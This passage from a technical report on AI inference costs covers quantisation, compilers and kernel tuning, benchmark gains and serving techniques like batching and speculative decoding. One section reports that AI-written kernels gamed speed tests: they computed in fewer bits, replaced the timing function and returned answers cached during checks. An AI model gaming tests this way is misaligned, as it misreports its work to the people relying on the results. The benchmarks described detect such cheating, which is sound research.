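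The 70-billion-weight model from earlier examples would shrink from 140 gigabytes to 37 in MXFP4 or 39 in NVFP4. Real files are usually a little larger because developers keep sensitive parts in more bits. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models store their experts in MXFP4, but the file sizes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) imply an average of about 4.5 bits per weight for the larger model and 5.3 for the smaller one.

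### What fewer bits speed up

Weights stay the same once training ends, so software can round them in advance. *Activations*, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, are new for every token, so the chip has to round them while the model runs. They are also harder to round. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports activation outliers up to 100 times the average.

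If only the weights are stored in four bits, the chip reads them, converts them back to 16 bits and multiplies as before. This saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic. It still speeds up generation for a single user, because that speed depends mainly on bandwidth.

To speed up the arithmetic as well, software must quantise the activations, because GPUs generally need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision*). The chip also needs circuits for that format. Faster arithmetic helps most with reading prompts and serving large batches, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026).

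Speed increases by less than the reduction in bits. Egiazarian and colleagues tested 4-bit weights and activations on a B200 and measured speedups over 16 bits of up to 3.6-fold for a single layer but only 2.2-fold for a whole model. On the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, a whole model ran almost four times as fast.

Poor software can make a model slower when it is stored in fewer bits. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, took up 62 gigabytes in BF16 on an H100 accelerator and generated about 145 tokens a second. An 8-bit version took up 34 gigabytes and generated 155 tokens a second. A 4-bit version took up 18 gigabytes but generated only 31 tokens a second, because the serving program's code for that format was broken.

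Quantising the **KV cache** is a separate step from quantising the weights. In the earlier example, a B200 running a 70-billion-weight model in a 100,000-token session could generate at most 46 tokens a second. NVFP4 would shrink the weights 3.6-fold but raise this limit only 2.4-fold, to 110, because the cache would still take up 33 gigabytes. Also storing the cache in 8 bits would raise the limit to 143 and leave room for nine such sessions instead of four. Kumar and colleagues varied the cache's precision during training and found that it affected the loss in much the same way as the precision of weights and activations.

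### Ways to lose less accuracy

The simplest method rounds every number to the nearest available value, treating each error separately. *GPTQ* rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to offset the error, so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Suppose a layer adds two inputs that are always equal, each with a weight of 1.4, and only whole numbers are available. Simple rounding turns both weights into 1, for a total of 2 instead of 2.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1, adds the missing 0.4 to the second and rounds the resulting 1.8 to 2. The total is 3, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

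*AWQ* and *SmoothQuant* both use the fact that dividing one of a layer's inputs by ten and multiplying the matching weights by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged. *AWQ* enlarges the weights that multiply the largest inputs, which reduces those weights' relative error when they are rounded. *SmoothQuant* shrinks outliers in the activations, which makes the activations easier to round but the weights somewhat harder.

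Rotation mixes the values in a block so that no value is much larger than the rest. A *Hadamard* rotation turns the four values 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, halving the largest. Software applies a matching rotation to the weights. When the layer multiplies the values by the weights, the two rotations cancel exactly.

These methods all start from a finished model. *Quantisation-aware training* instead lets the model adapt to the rounding. At each step, the program computes the loss with rounded weights but applies the correction to a full-precision copy. Corrections that are each much too small to move a weight to the next available value can therefore add up over many steps. The original model often serves as a teacher, as in distillation.

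The best method depends on the format. Across six models with 4-bit weights and activations, Frumkin and colleagues found that rotating blocks of 32 values raised MXFP4's average score by 1.17 percentage points but lowered NVFP4's by 0.45. NVFP4's small blocks and finer scales probably leave little error for a rotation to reduce. GPTQ raised MXFP4's score by 1.32 points and NVFP4's by 0.78.

### How much accuracy four bits cost

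Egiazarian and colleagues ran a large comparison of formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding both weights and activations. They used four tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday language understanding. The table gives the share of the 16-bit model's average score that each version kept. (INT4 has 16 evenly spaced values.)

| Format | Simple rounding | Best method tested |
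|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| NVFP4 | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| INT4 | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| MXFP4 | 87.8% | 93.3% |

Storing models in eight bits lowered their scores very little in these tests, but four bits caused a noticeable drop with every method. Larger models lost less, keeping up to 98% or 99% of their scores in both FP4 formats. The loss also varied by test, which the averages don't show. Simple rounding to MXFP4 cut the score by 5 or 6 points on the two language tests, but by 17 points, from 85 to 68, on the school mathematics problems.

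Later work has narrowed the gap between the FP4 formats. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that better scales reduced MXFP4's disadvantage from 10% to less than 1% on average. Frumkin and colleagues found that each format did best on some models. They work for AMD, which makes chips that support MXFP4.

They also recovered the same Llama model's 16-bit scores by keeping 4-bit weights but using 6-bit activations. It scored 85.7% on school mathematics, compared with 85.4% in BF16. This was the best of many settings tested on one model. Across their wider set of experiments, using 6-bit weights as well added another 1.26 points on average, so 4-bit weights still lose some accuracy.

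### Models released in four bits

Some developers now release their models in four bits, so that users get the version the developer tested. OpenAI used MXFP4 expert weights in the last stage of training the gpt-oss models. Moonshot did the same with INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and says on Kimi's website that this roughly doubled the generation speed. Artificial Analysis (2025) puts the model's size at about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for its 8-bit predecessor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts in FP4 and the rest in FP8, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

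Moonshot reports all of K2 Thinking's benchmark results at INT4 precision. The results therefore include any accuracy lost to rounding, but they don't measure how well a 16-bit version would have done.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions of Google's model made with quantisation-aware training, including a mobile one that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. In *QUASAR* (2026), Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested the small Gemma-4 E4B on ten difficult benchmarks. It averaged 38.1% in BF16 and 31.9% after simple rounding to INT4. Training recovered only part of that loss. Google's own INT4 version scored 34.0%, and the paper's training method, also called QUASAR, reached 35.8% after five hours of distillation.

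### Damage that average scores hide

The long outputs of reasoning models give small errors more time to accumulate. Counathe and colleagues quantised Qwen3.5-9B to NVFP4, weights and activations, and tested it on mathematics, science, programming and long texts:

| Version | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | RULER (long texts) | MRCR above 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 60.9% | 74.5% | 90.1% | 74.5% |
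| GPTQ | 39.4% | 29.9% | 91.3% | 44.6% |
| Standard quantisation-aware training | 52.6% | 65.3% | 89.8% | 52.3% |
| QUASAR | 55.7% | 68.8% | 90.5% | 63.8% |

The GPTQ version often failed to finish long answers, but RULER alone revealed no harm. Comparing the models' predictions token by token was also misleading, because the GPTQ version was closer to the original than the one with standard quantisation-aware training. The damage varies greatly between models. Under GPTQ in the same format, the older Qwen3-8B lost only about 4 points, from 41.3% to 37.5%.

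Quantised models may also write longer answers. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a reasoning model's answers were 15% to 18% longer with 3-bit weights than with 4-bit weights. Cutting the weights from four bits to three reduces the memory read per token by about a quarter, but the longer answers would lower the saving per task to between 11% and 14%. The model averaged 63.5% on five tests in BF16, 62% to 65% with 4-bit weights and 56% to 57% with 3-bit weights.

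Small reasoning models can lose accuracy when stored in four bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a significant drop in law, mathematics and science scores when GPTQ reduced one such model to INT4, at every reasoning length the researchers allowed. They used eight bits for the rest of their work.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that accuracy losses grow with the length of the input. On tasks that involved finding information in long texts, accuracy could fall up to five times as much in other languages as in English. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found that 4-bit weights typically hurt performance more in languages outside the Indo-European, Latin-script group. These larger losses are easy to miss in the average score of a mostly English benchmark. If accuracy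 falls by one point on the 90% of questions that are in English and by five points on the rest, the average falls by only 1.4 points.

### Below four bits

Accuracy falls much faster below four bits. Counathe and colleagues reduced the weights of two models to four, three and two bits and averaged the scores on reasoning, programming and long-text tests:

| Bits per weight | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPTQ | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, QUASAR | Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | Llama-3.1-8B, QUASAR |
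|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 65.7% | 66.1% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 59.5% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 34.8% | 2.3% | 25.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters at four bits, but at two bits GPTQ makes both models unusable. QUASAR, which searches at every training step for the scale that raises the loss least, keeps about half of Qwen's score at two bits. The best of the other training methods keeps less than a third.

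Some developers go further and train ternary models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and take about 1.58 bits each. PrismML has released 1-bit and ternary models with up to 8 billion weights, according to *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists DeepGrove's Maple, a ternary reasoning model with 20 billion weights. These models are worth using only if they give better answers than ordinary models that fit in the same memory. An 8-billion-weight model at two bits, for example, takes up as much memory as a 4-billion-weight model at four.

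### Do heavily trained models lose more?

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models at different precisions, then rounded their weights to still fewer bits. The extra loss from this rounding followed the formula

**extra loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/γ)**

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights and P is the number of bits after rounding. The other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the extra loss by the same factor. Because *a* and *b* are similar, the extra loss depends mainly on the number of training tokens per weight. A possible explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. The formula even implies that, beyond some point, more training makes the quantised model worse.

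If this holds for large models, quantisation conflicts with another way of saving money, which is training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers often do this because a small model is cheap to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. Quantisation would reduce such a model's accuracy more than that of a larger model trained on the same text.

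In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) blame the damage from rounding on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The team quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage rose early in training, stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

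They then trained small models of their own. With Kumar and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, the damage grew with the amount of data, as the formula predicts. When they instead held the learning rate constant until a short final decline, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million. Higher learning rates reduced the damage, as did averaging the weights from several points in training.

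This is strong evidence against a fixed penalty for more data, since SmolLM3 was trained on over 3,000 tokens per weight, more than any model Kumar and colleagues trained. But the smallest model still got somewhat worse with more data. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) gives a formula for 4-bit quantisation-aware training in which error also rises with the number of training tokens, and falls with model size. Heavily trained models can therefore lose more accuracy when quantised, but developers have some control over how much.

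### Training in four bits

Low precision can also make training cheaper. Kumar and colleagues found in experiments that a model trained in fewer bits behaved as if it had fewer weights. Assuming the compute needed for arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, they calculated that seven or eight bits give the best result for a fixed compute budget of any size. Training below four bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

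Better methods have since made 4-bit training more practical. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia used NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, to train a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training, and it scored about the same on most benchmarks.

In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the best available 4-bit recipe on a 430-million-weight model. The model's loss was still 1.07% higher than in BF16. Closing such a gap would take very roughly 30% more computation, according to the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. Kim and colleagues argue that more training can't remove all of the gap, because some weights keep jumping back and forth between two neighbouring values. This remainder matters more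 as larger budgets reduce the other sources of loss. The optimal number of bits in their formula therefore rises with the budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues' optimum stays the same. Kim and colleagues' models had at most 0.9 billion weights, so the prediction for large training runs is an extrapolation.

### A saving with a floor

Unlike better algorithms, quantisation has an obvious limit, because a weight can't take up fewer than zero bits. Going from 16 bits to MXFP4 shrinks the weights 3.8-fold. Switching to ternary weights would shrink them by at most another 2.7-fold, even if they needed no scales and lost no accuracy.

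The minimum practical number of bits per weight depends on the model and is still changing. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that larger models can match full precision with fewer bits, and that the minimum depends on the amount of training data. QUASAR's results suggest that 3-bit models could become much better. For now, four bits per weight is a reasonable minimum for general use, provided someone has tested the model on long answers and in the languages its users speak.

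Developers are also storing models in fewer bits before release, which leaves users less room to shrink them. A user could once download a 16-bit model and shrink it almost fourfold. K2 Thinking and the gpt-oss models are released with most of their weights already in four bits, so making them much smaller means going to three bits or fewer, where the accuracy losses are large.

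## Same-hardware benchmarks: compilers and tuned code

Good code can speed up a model without any change to its weights or the chip, just as bad code slowed the four-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that rerun the same model on the same chip after programmers have improved the software.

### From a model's description to the chip

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a list of operations: multiply these activations by that matrix, add two lists, normalise the result. A chip can't run this list directly, so a compiler turns it into *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on many numbers in parallel. The compiler drops steps that don't affect the result, merges some of the others, decides where in memory to store each intermediate result, and translates everything into the chip's instructions.

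Merging operations saves memory traffic. Suppose a model has to multiply 100 million numbers by 3 and then add 1 to each. At two bytes each, the numbers take up 200 megabytes.

| Step | Two kernels | One merged kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Read the original numbers | 200 MB | 200 MB |
| Write the products | 200 MB | – |
| Read the products | 200 MB | – |
| Write the sums | 200 MB | 200 MB |
| Total traffic | 800 MB | 400 MB |
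| Time on a B200 | 100 microseconds | 50 microseconds |

The merged kernel keeps each product in the processor until it has added the 1. Both versions do the same arithmetic, which takes only a few microseconds.

Merging also saves the time spent starting and stopping kernels, which matters most when a chip serves one user very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, a large model that reads about 21 gigabytes of 4-bit weights per token. Eight B200s together read 64 terabytes a second, so bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens a second. The best conventional software reached 256. A program called TileRT, which compiles all of token generation into a single kernel that runs continuously, reached 494 on eight B200s, even with 8-bit weights. But it serves only one user at a time. On longer prompts, it produced 160 tokens a second per chip. A conventional system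 on newer chips produced 240, but each of its users got less than half the speed of TileRT's single user.

### FlashAttention

In attention, the model scores tokens against one another. A simple program puts the scores in a table with one row and one column per token. For a text of 32,000 tokens, each head in each layer needs a table of about a billion scores, or 2 gigabytes. The program writes the table to HBM, reads it back to turn the scores into proportions, writes the proportions, and reads them to compute a weighted average of the tokens' values. This moves about 8 gigabytes for each head, although the keys and values take up only 8 megabytes each.

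*FlashAttention* (Dao and colleagues, 2022) never writes the table to HBM. It splits the inputs into blocks, or *tiles*, small enough for the fast memory on the processor, and does all the steps on them in one kernel. It keeps running totals of the weights and the weighted values, so it can make the proportions add up to one without having every score in advance. Suppose four tokens have weights of 2, 6, 8 and 4 and values of 10, 20, 5 and 30. The first two give a weighted sum of 140 and a total weight of 8. The next two add 160 to the sum and 12 to the weight. Dividing 300 by 20 gives 15, exactly what the full table would give.

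FlashAttention hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. Dao and colleagues pointed out that many earlier attempts at faster attention had cut FLOP but ignored memory access, and so didn't always save time. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention's memory traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, but is far smaller than standard attention's. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, so unlike quantisation or skipping tokens, FlashAttention by design sacrifices no accuracy. Rounding can still cause problems, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses training failures with FlashAttention in low precision.

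### Searching for the fastest version

The best tile size depends on the chip. In a matrix multiplication, doubling the sides of a square tile halves the reads from memory but quadruples the space the results need on the processor. A tile that is slightly too large may spill into slower memory. Programmers therefore often use autotuning, in which software tries many versions of a kernel, times each on the real chip and keeps the fastest. Four tile heights, four widths and three ways of dividing up the work already give 48 versions.

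Several tools automate parts of this work. XLA, a compiler from Google, compiles a model's whole list of operations into merged code for TPUs and other chips. PyTorch has a similar function, torch.compile, which a developer can often add in one line. On GPUs, torch.compile generates many of its kernels in Triton, a language where the programmer describes what happens to each tile and a compiler handles the finer details. People also write Triton by hand when the automatic version is too slow.

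### Same chip, newer software

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks whose rules fix the models and the accuracy they must reach. Nvidia compares its GB300 results from the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds, measured in tokens per second per chip. In the server test, requests arrive over time and must be answered quickly, while in the offline test they are all available at the start.

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Factor |
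|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

At the $1.94 per chip-hour estimated earlier, the gain in the first row would lower the cost of a million tokens from 18.5 cents to 6.7 cents. Nvidia attributes the DeepSeek gains to faster and merged kernels and to a better division of requests among the chips, so compilers and kernels account for only part of the gains. For the September 2026 round, Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further gain of up to 1.6-fold from software.

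SemiAnalysis retests chips continuously in its open benchmark InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, and has recorded larger jumps:

- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300.** Output rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June 2026, at the same speed for each user, according to PyTorch. The June version also used multi-token prediction, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together.
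- **Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X.** Peak output rose from 1,300 to 6,400 between February and May. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* credits three kernel updates and a decision to split the model over two or four chips instead of eight.
- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X.** Output rose from 20 to 2,256 in 26 days, or 110-fold, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. The first version, from the day after the model's release, barely worked, and one of the improvements was a switch to 4-bit weights.

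The 110-fold gain mostly measures how bad the first version was. Llama 3.1 405B, which programmers had been tuning for well over a year, gained at most 1.5-fold in MLPerf. So buyers can expect costs to fall a lot in the first few months after a new model or chip comes out, and much less after that.

Companies submit their own MLPerf results and can spend months tuning for a handful of tests that a customer's work may not resemble. Tuning can matter more than the chip. Red Hat says its open-source software on the B200 beat the best entry on the newer B300 by 50% in one test. The choice of settings matters too. AMD complains in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that Nvidia compared costs using 4-bit numbers and aggressive multi-token prediction, both of which favoured Nvidia. AMD finds its own chip materially cheaper per token at high load with 8-bit numbers and no multi-token prediction.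 But AMD's comparison is also selective, because few buyers would turn off a technique that works.

### Why ordinary compilers gained so little

These gains look very fast compared with those from ordinary compilers. In 1998 Todd Proebsting proposed, by analogy with Moore's law, that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. At that rate, the 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 would have taken about 26 years.

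*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the idea by comparing standard benchmark programs with and without compiler optimisation. On average, optimisation made eight everyday programs, which mostly handle whole numbers, run 3.3 times as fast, and nine scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over 45 years of research, these gains come to about 3% and 5% a year, compared with 60% a year for hardware. The test may understate compilers' progress, because even the "unoptimised" code used some clever techniques. The scientific figure is also shaky, because Scott compiled the slow versions with the free GNU compiler, while the fast results came from Compaq, the computer's maker.

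AI code can improve faster partly because a model spends most of its time in a few kinds of operation, each worth tuning for months, whereas an ordinary program has thousands of different parts. But Scott measured the entire contribution of general-purpose compilers up to then, while the AI benchmarks measure how quickly programmers catch up with a new chip and a new model. Much of that gain disappears when the next chip arrives and the work begins again, so it would be a mistake to extend a 2.77-fold gain in half a year into a permanent trend.

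### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now do some of this tuning. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) starts with a working program and an automatic scoring test. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a language model proposes changes to the code, the system compiles and scores each version, and the best correct ones become the starting points for further changes.

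AlphaEvolve found better tile sizes for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, making the kernel 23% faster on average, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Google reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also improved the attention code that XLA had generated. *Magellan* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to the optimisation rules inside compilers, where one improvement could benefit many programs.

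Speed tests for such kernels are easy to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 AI-written submissions, 14.5% of the total, for exploiting the test. The most common trick, used in 259 of them, was to calculate in fewer bits than the task required and convert the answer back. Another 134 replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times. Others moved work to a queue that the timer didn't measure, or saved the right answer during the correctness check and returned it during the speed test.

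KernelBench, a widely used test, asks models to write kernels that beat PyTorch's own. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) made it stricter by letting PyTorch use a faster number format and adding hidden correctness tests. Even so, 453 kernels from five models still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models examined the code, and the researchers confirmed cheating in only six cases. Most of the remaining speedups therefore seem real, though a faster kernel may do little for a whole model. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) checks whether it helps by running each kernel in real serving software and measuring the delay users would see and the accuracy of the answers. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

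The strongest results of 2026 improve on code that experts had already tuned. In *CAKE* (2026), an AI agent wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, a new attention design, without seeing the official kernel's code. On a B200, the agent's kernel was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official one across six input sizes, and it worked in a complete system serving the Kimi-K3 model. When the agent started from a good existing kernel for another operation, it cut the running time by 18% to 23%.

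In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), doubleAI makes a larger claim for Maxwell, an AI system it sells. The company says Maxwell tuned DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s to three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and beat every comparable result published for the newer GB300. The result covers the whole serving system, so it isn't directly comparable with *CAKE*'s. SemiAnalysis, writing about TileRT, thinks AI agents speed up tuning within known patterns but really new designs still need experts.

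### New chip, new code

Tuned code is much less portable than the ideas behind it. FlashAttention's tiles have to match the fast memory of each GPU generation, and FlashAttention-3's gains from 8-bit arithmetic aren't available on the A100 or older chips. TileRT has to fix almost every detail in advance, so a new attention design can invalidate much of the work. In August 2026 its public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

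Rewriting code is hardest for chips that few people program. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026) explains that developers tuned most inference software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and users of Huawei's Ascend chips had to adapt it themselves. In October 2026, DeepSeek released its own serving software, DeepInfer, with support for both companies' chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses in production to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend.

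An expert quoted in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) says that simply moving code to another chip wastes much of that chip's computing power. DeepSeek reworked the calculations, memory access and communication between chips for Ascend. Its software also prepares the next batch of work while the chip is processing the current one, so the chip doesn't sit idle. DeepSeek has not released the shared cache or the software that balances work between copies of the model, so another team would have to supply both.

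With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user received 138 tokens a second. 叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, adds that each chip earned 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. These are DeepSeek's own figures for a complete service, in which 97.2% of the input came from cached results. They show that Ascend can handle commercial traffic, but we can't tell how much the new code contributed without a figure for the same chips before the tuning.

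Open projects bring some of these gains to home machines. Many people run models on their own computers with llama.cpp, which has separate kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips. When a contributor improves a kernel, everyone with that kind of chip can get the improvement in an update. Chip companies help too. Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that a workstation with four of Intel's Arc Pro B70 graphics cards ran up to 36% faster in September 2026 than in the previous round, and that Intel contributes its improvements for Xeon processors to widely used AI frameworks.

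Code for data-centre chips often needs changes before it runs well on a home card, even one of the same generation. Memory bandwidth also limits how much a home user can gain from tuned code. An RTX 5090 can read a 16-gigabyte model 112 times a second. If its current software reads all the weights for each token and generates 90 tokens a second, perfect kernels would increase its speed by at most 24%.

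## Serving tests and operators' figures: more answers from each chip

Once memory bandwidth is the limit, tuned code can't do much more for a single user. A company with thousands of users can get round that limit, because one pass over the weights can produce a token for many of them at once. *Serving software* arranges this by choosing which requests each chip handles together and where to store their caches. Open tests measure how much it saves, and a few operators have published figures from their own data centres.

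### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a model has 30 billion weights of one byte each, the chip therefore takes 9 milliseconds to read them all, but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

The model can process a whole prompt in one pass, a phase engineers call *prefill*. A prompt of 4,000 tokens needs 9 milliseconds of reading and 120 milliseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic limits the speed.

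Writing the answer (*decode*) takes a separate pass for each token. The passes for a 4,000-token answer take 36 seconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.12 seconds of that, so the circuits that do it are idle nearly all the time.

### One pass for many users

The H100 can make about 112 passes a second over this model, so a single user gets 112 tokens a second, or 402,000 an hour. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost about $5. If 64 users share each pass, the chip produces 64 times as many tokens, and a million cost about 8 cents.

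That figure leaves out the KV cache, which the users can't share. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token and each user's text is 4,000 tokens long, each user adds 0.4 gigabytes to every pass.

| Users at once | Read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 GB | 110 | 110 | $5.04 |
| 16 | 36.4 GB | 92 | 1,470 | 38 cents |
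| 64 | 55.6 GB | 60 | 3,860 | 14 cents |
| 125 | 80 GB | 42 | 5,230 | 11 cents |

The gain stops at 125 users because they fill the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. More memory would help only a little. The chip has to read 0.4 gigabytes of cache for every token it produces, so the cost can't fall below 6.6 cents however many users share the weights. Smaller caches and low-bit formats lower this minimum.

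With very short texts, arithmetic becomes the limit instead. At about 300 users, the calculations for one pass take as long as reading the weights. Adding more users slows the others down and leaves the cost at about 1.7 cents.

Idle time also raises the cost. If 64 users are present for half the day and none for the other half, a million tokens cost 29 cents instead of 14.

### Continuous batching

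Early serving programs collected a batch of requests, ran it until every answer was complete, and then started the next batch. Suppose four answers in a batch need 10, 20, 30 and 100 tokens. The chip makes 100 passes, each with room for four tokens, but produces only 160 tokens, so 60% of the places are empty. A user whose request arrives just after the batch starts has to wait for the longest answer to finish.

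*Orca* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) updates the batch after every pass, so a finished answer leaves at once and a waiting request takes its place. The requests then have texts of different lengths, which don't fit into one attention calculation. Orca therefore does the attention step separately for each request and batches only the steps that use the weights, where sharing saves the most.

The team compared Orca with Nvidia's FasterTransformer on a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, using invented requests with prompts of 32 to 512 tokens and answers of up to 128. At an average delay of 190 milliseconds per token, Orca handled 6.81 requests a second, 36.9 times FasterTransformer's 0.185.

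Much of this gain comes from the strict limit on delay, which was about twice the time a request needs when it runs alone. At 95 milliseconds per token and about 65 tokens per answer, a system processing one request at a time would handle 0.16 requests a second. FasterTransformer was therefore hardly batching. With a looser limit, it could have waited to form larger batches, and the gap would have been smaller.

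### Storing the cache in pages

An answer's length isn't known in advance, so older serving programs reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible text, and most of it stayed empty. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens.

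Their program, vLLM, divides the memory into small blocks, each with room for 16 tokens by default. It gives a request another block only when the last one is full, so the only wasted memory is the unfilled part of each request's last block. It keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. Operating systems manage a computer's memory in much the same way.

In the H100 example, a program that could use only 30% of the cache memory would have room for 37 users instead of 125, and a million tokens would cost 20 cents instead of 11. Kwon and colleagues measured similar or larger gains. At the same delay, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as FasterTransformer and Orca. The tests used models with 13 billion to 175 billion weights and requests whose lengths matched real chatbot conversations and a set of short instructions.

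Orca wasn't publicly available, so vLLM's developers wrote their own versions of it. On the conversations, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests as a version that always reserved the maximum length, but only 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as an idealised version that was given every answer's length in advance.

### Reusing the beginning of a prompt

The cache entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, their entries for that text are identical, so the chip can compute them just once, a technique called *prefix caching*. For example, a company's chatbot might put the same 3,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every conversation.

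Agents benefit most from caching because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. Caching cuts the total number of prompt tokens the chip processes from 5.05 million to 100,000, about a fiftieth. But if something near the beginning changes, such as an updated time in the instructions, the chip has to process everything after it again.

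*SGLang* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the caches of past requests in a tree, where texts with the same beginning share a branch. When memory runs short, it discards the branches unused for the longest time. The team measured up to 6.4 times the throughput of existing systems, including vLLM. They chose tasks with a lot of repeated text, such as agents and prompts that begin with the same worked examples, so this isn't a typical gain for unrelated questions.

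### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic circuits to check several guessed tokens at once. A small *draft* model quickly generates the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all in a single pass, as if they were a short prompt, and computes its probabilities at every position.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting the guesses that leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the program accepts it with probability

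**min(1, p ÷ q)**

After rejecting a guess, it discards the later ones and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model rated too low, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft model gives A 80% and B 20%, while the large model gives A 60% and B 40%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the program accepts three quarters of those proposals, so A appears 60% of the time. The program accepts B whenever it is proposed, which is 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects A and substitutes B. B therefore appears 40% of the time, as it would if the large model had written the text alone.

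If the program accepts each guess with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes γ tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

**(1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

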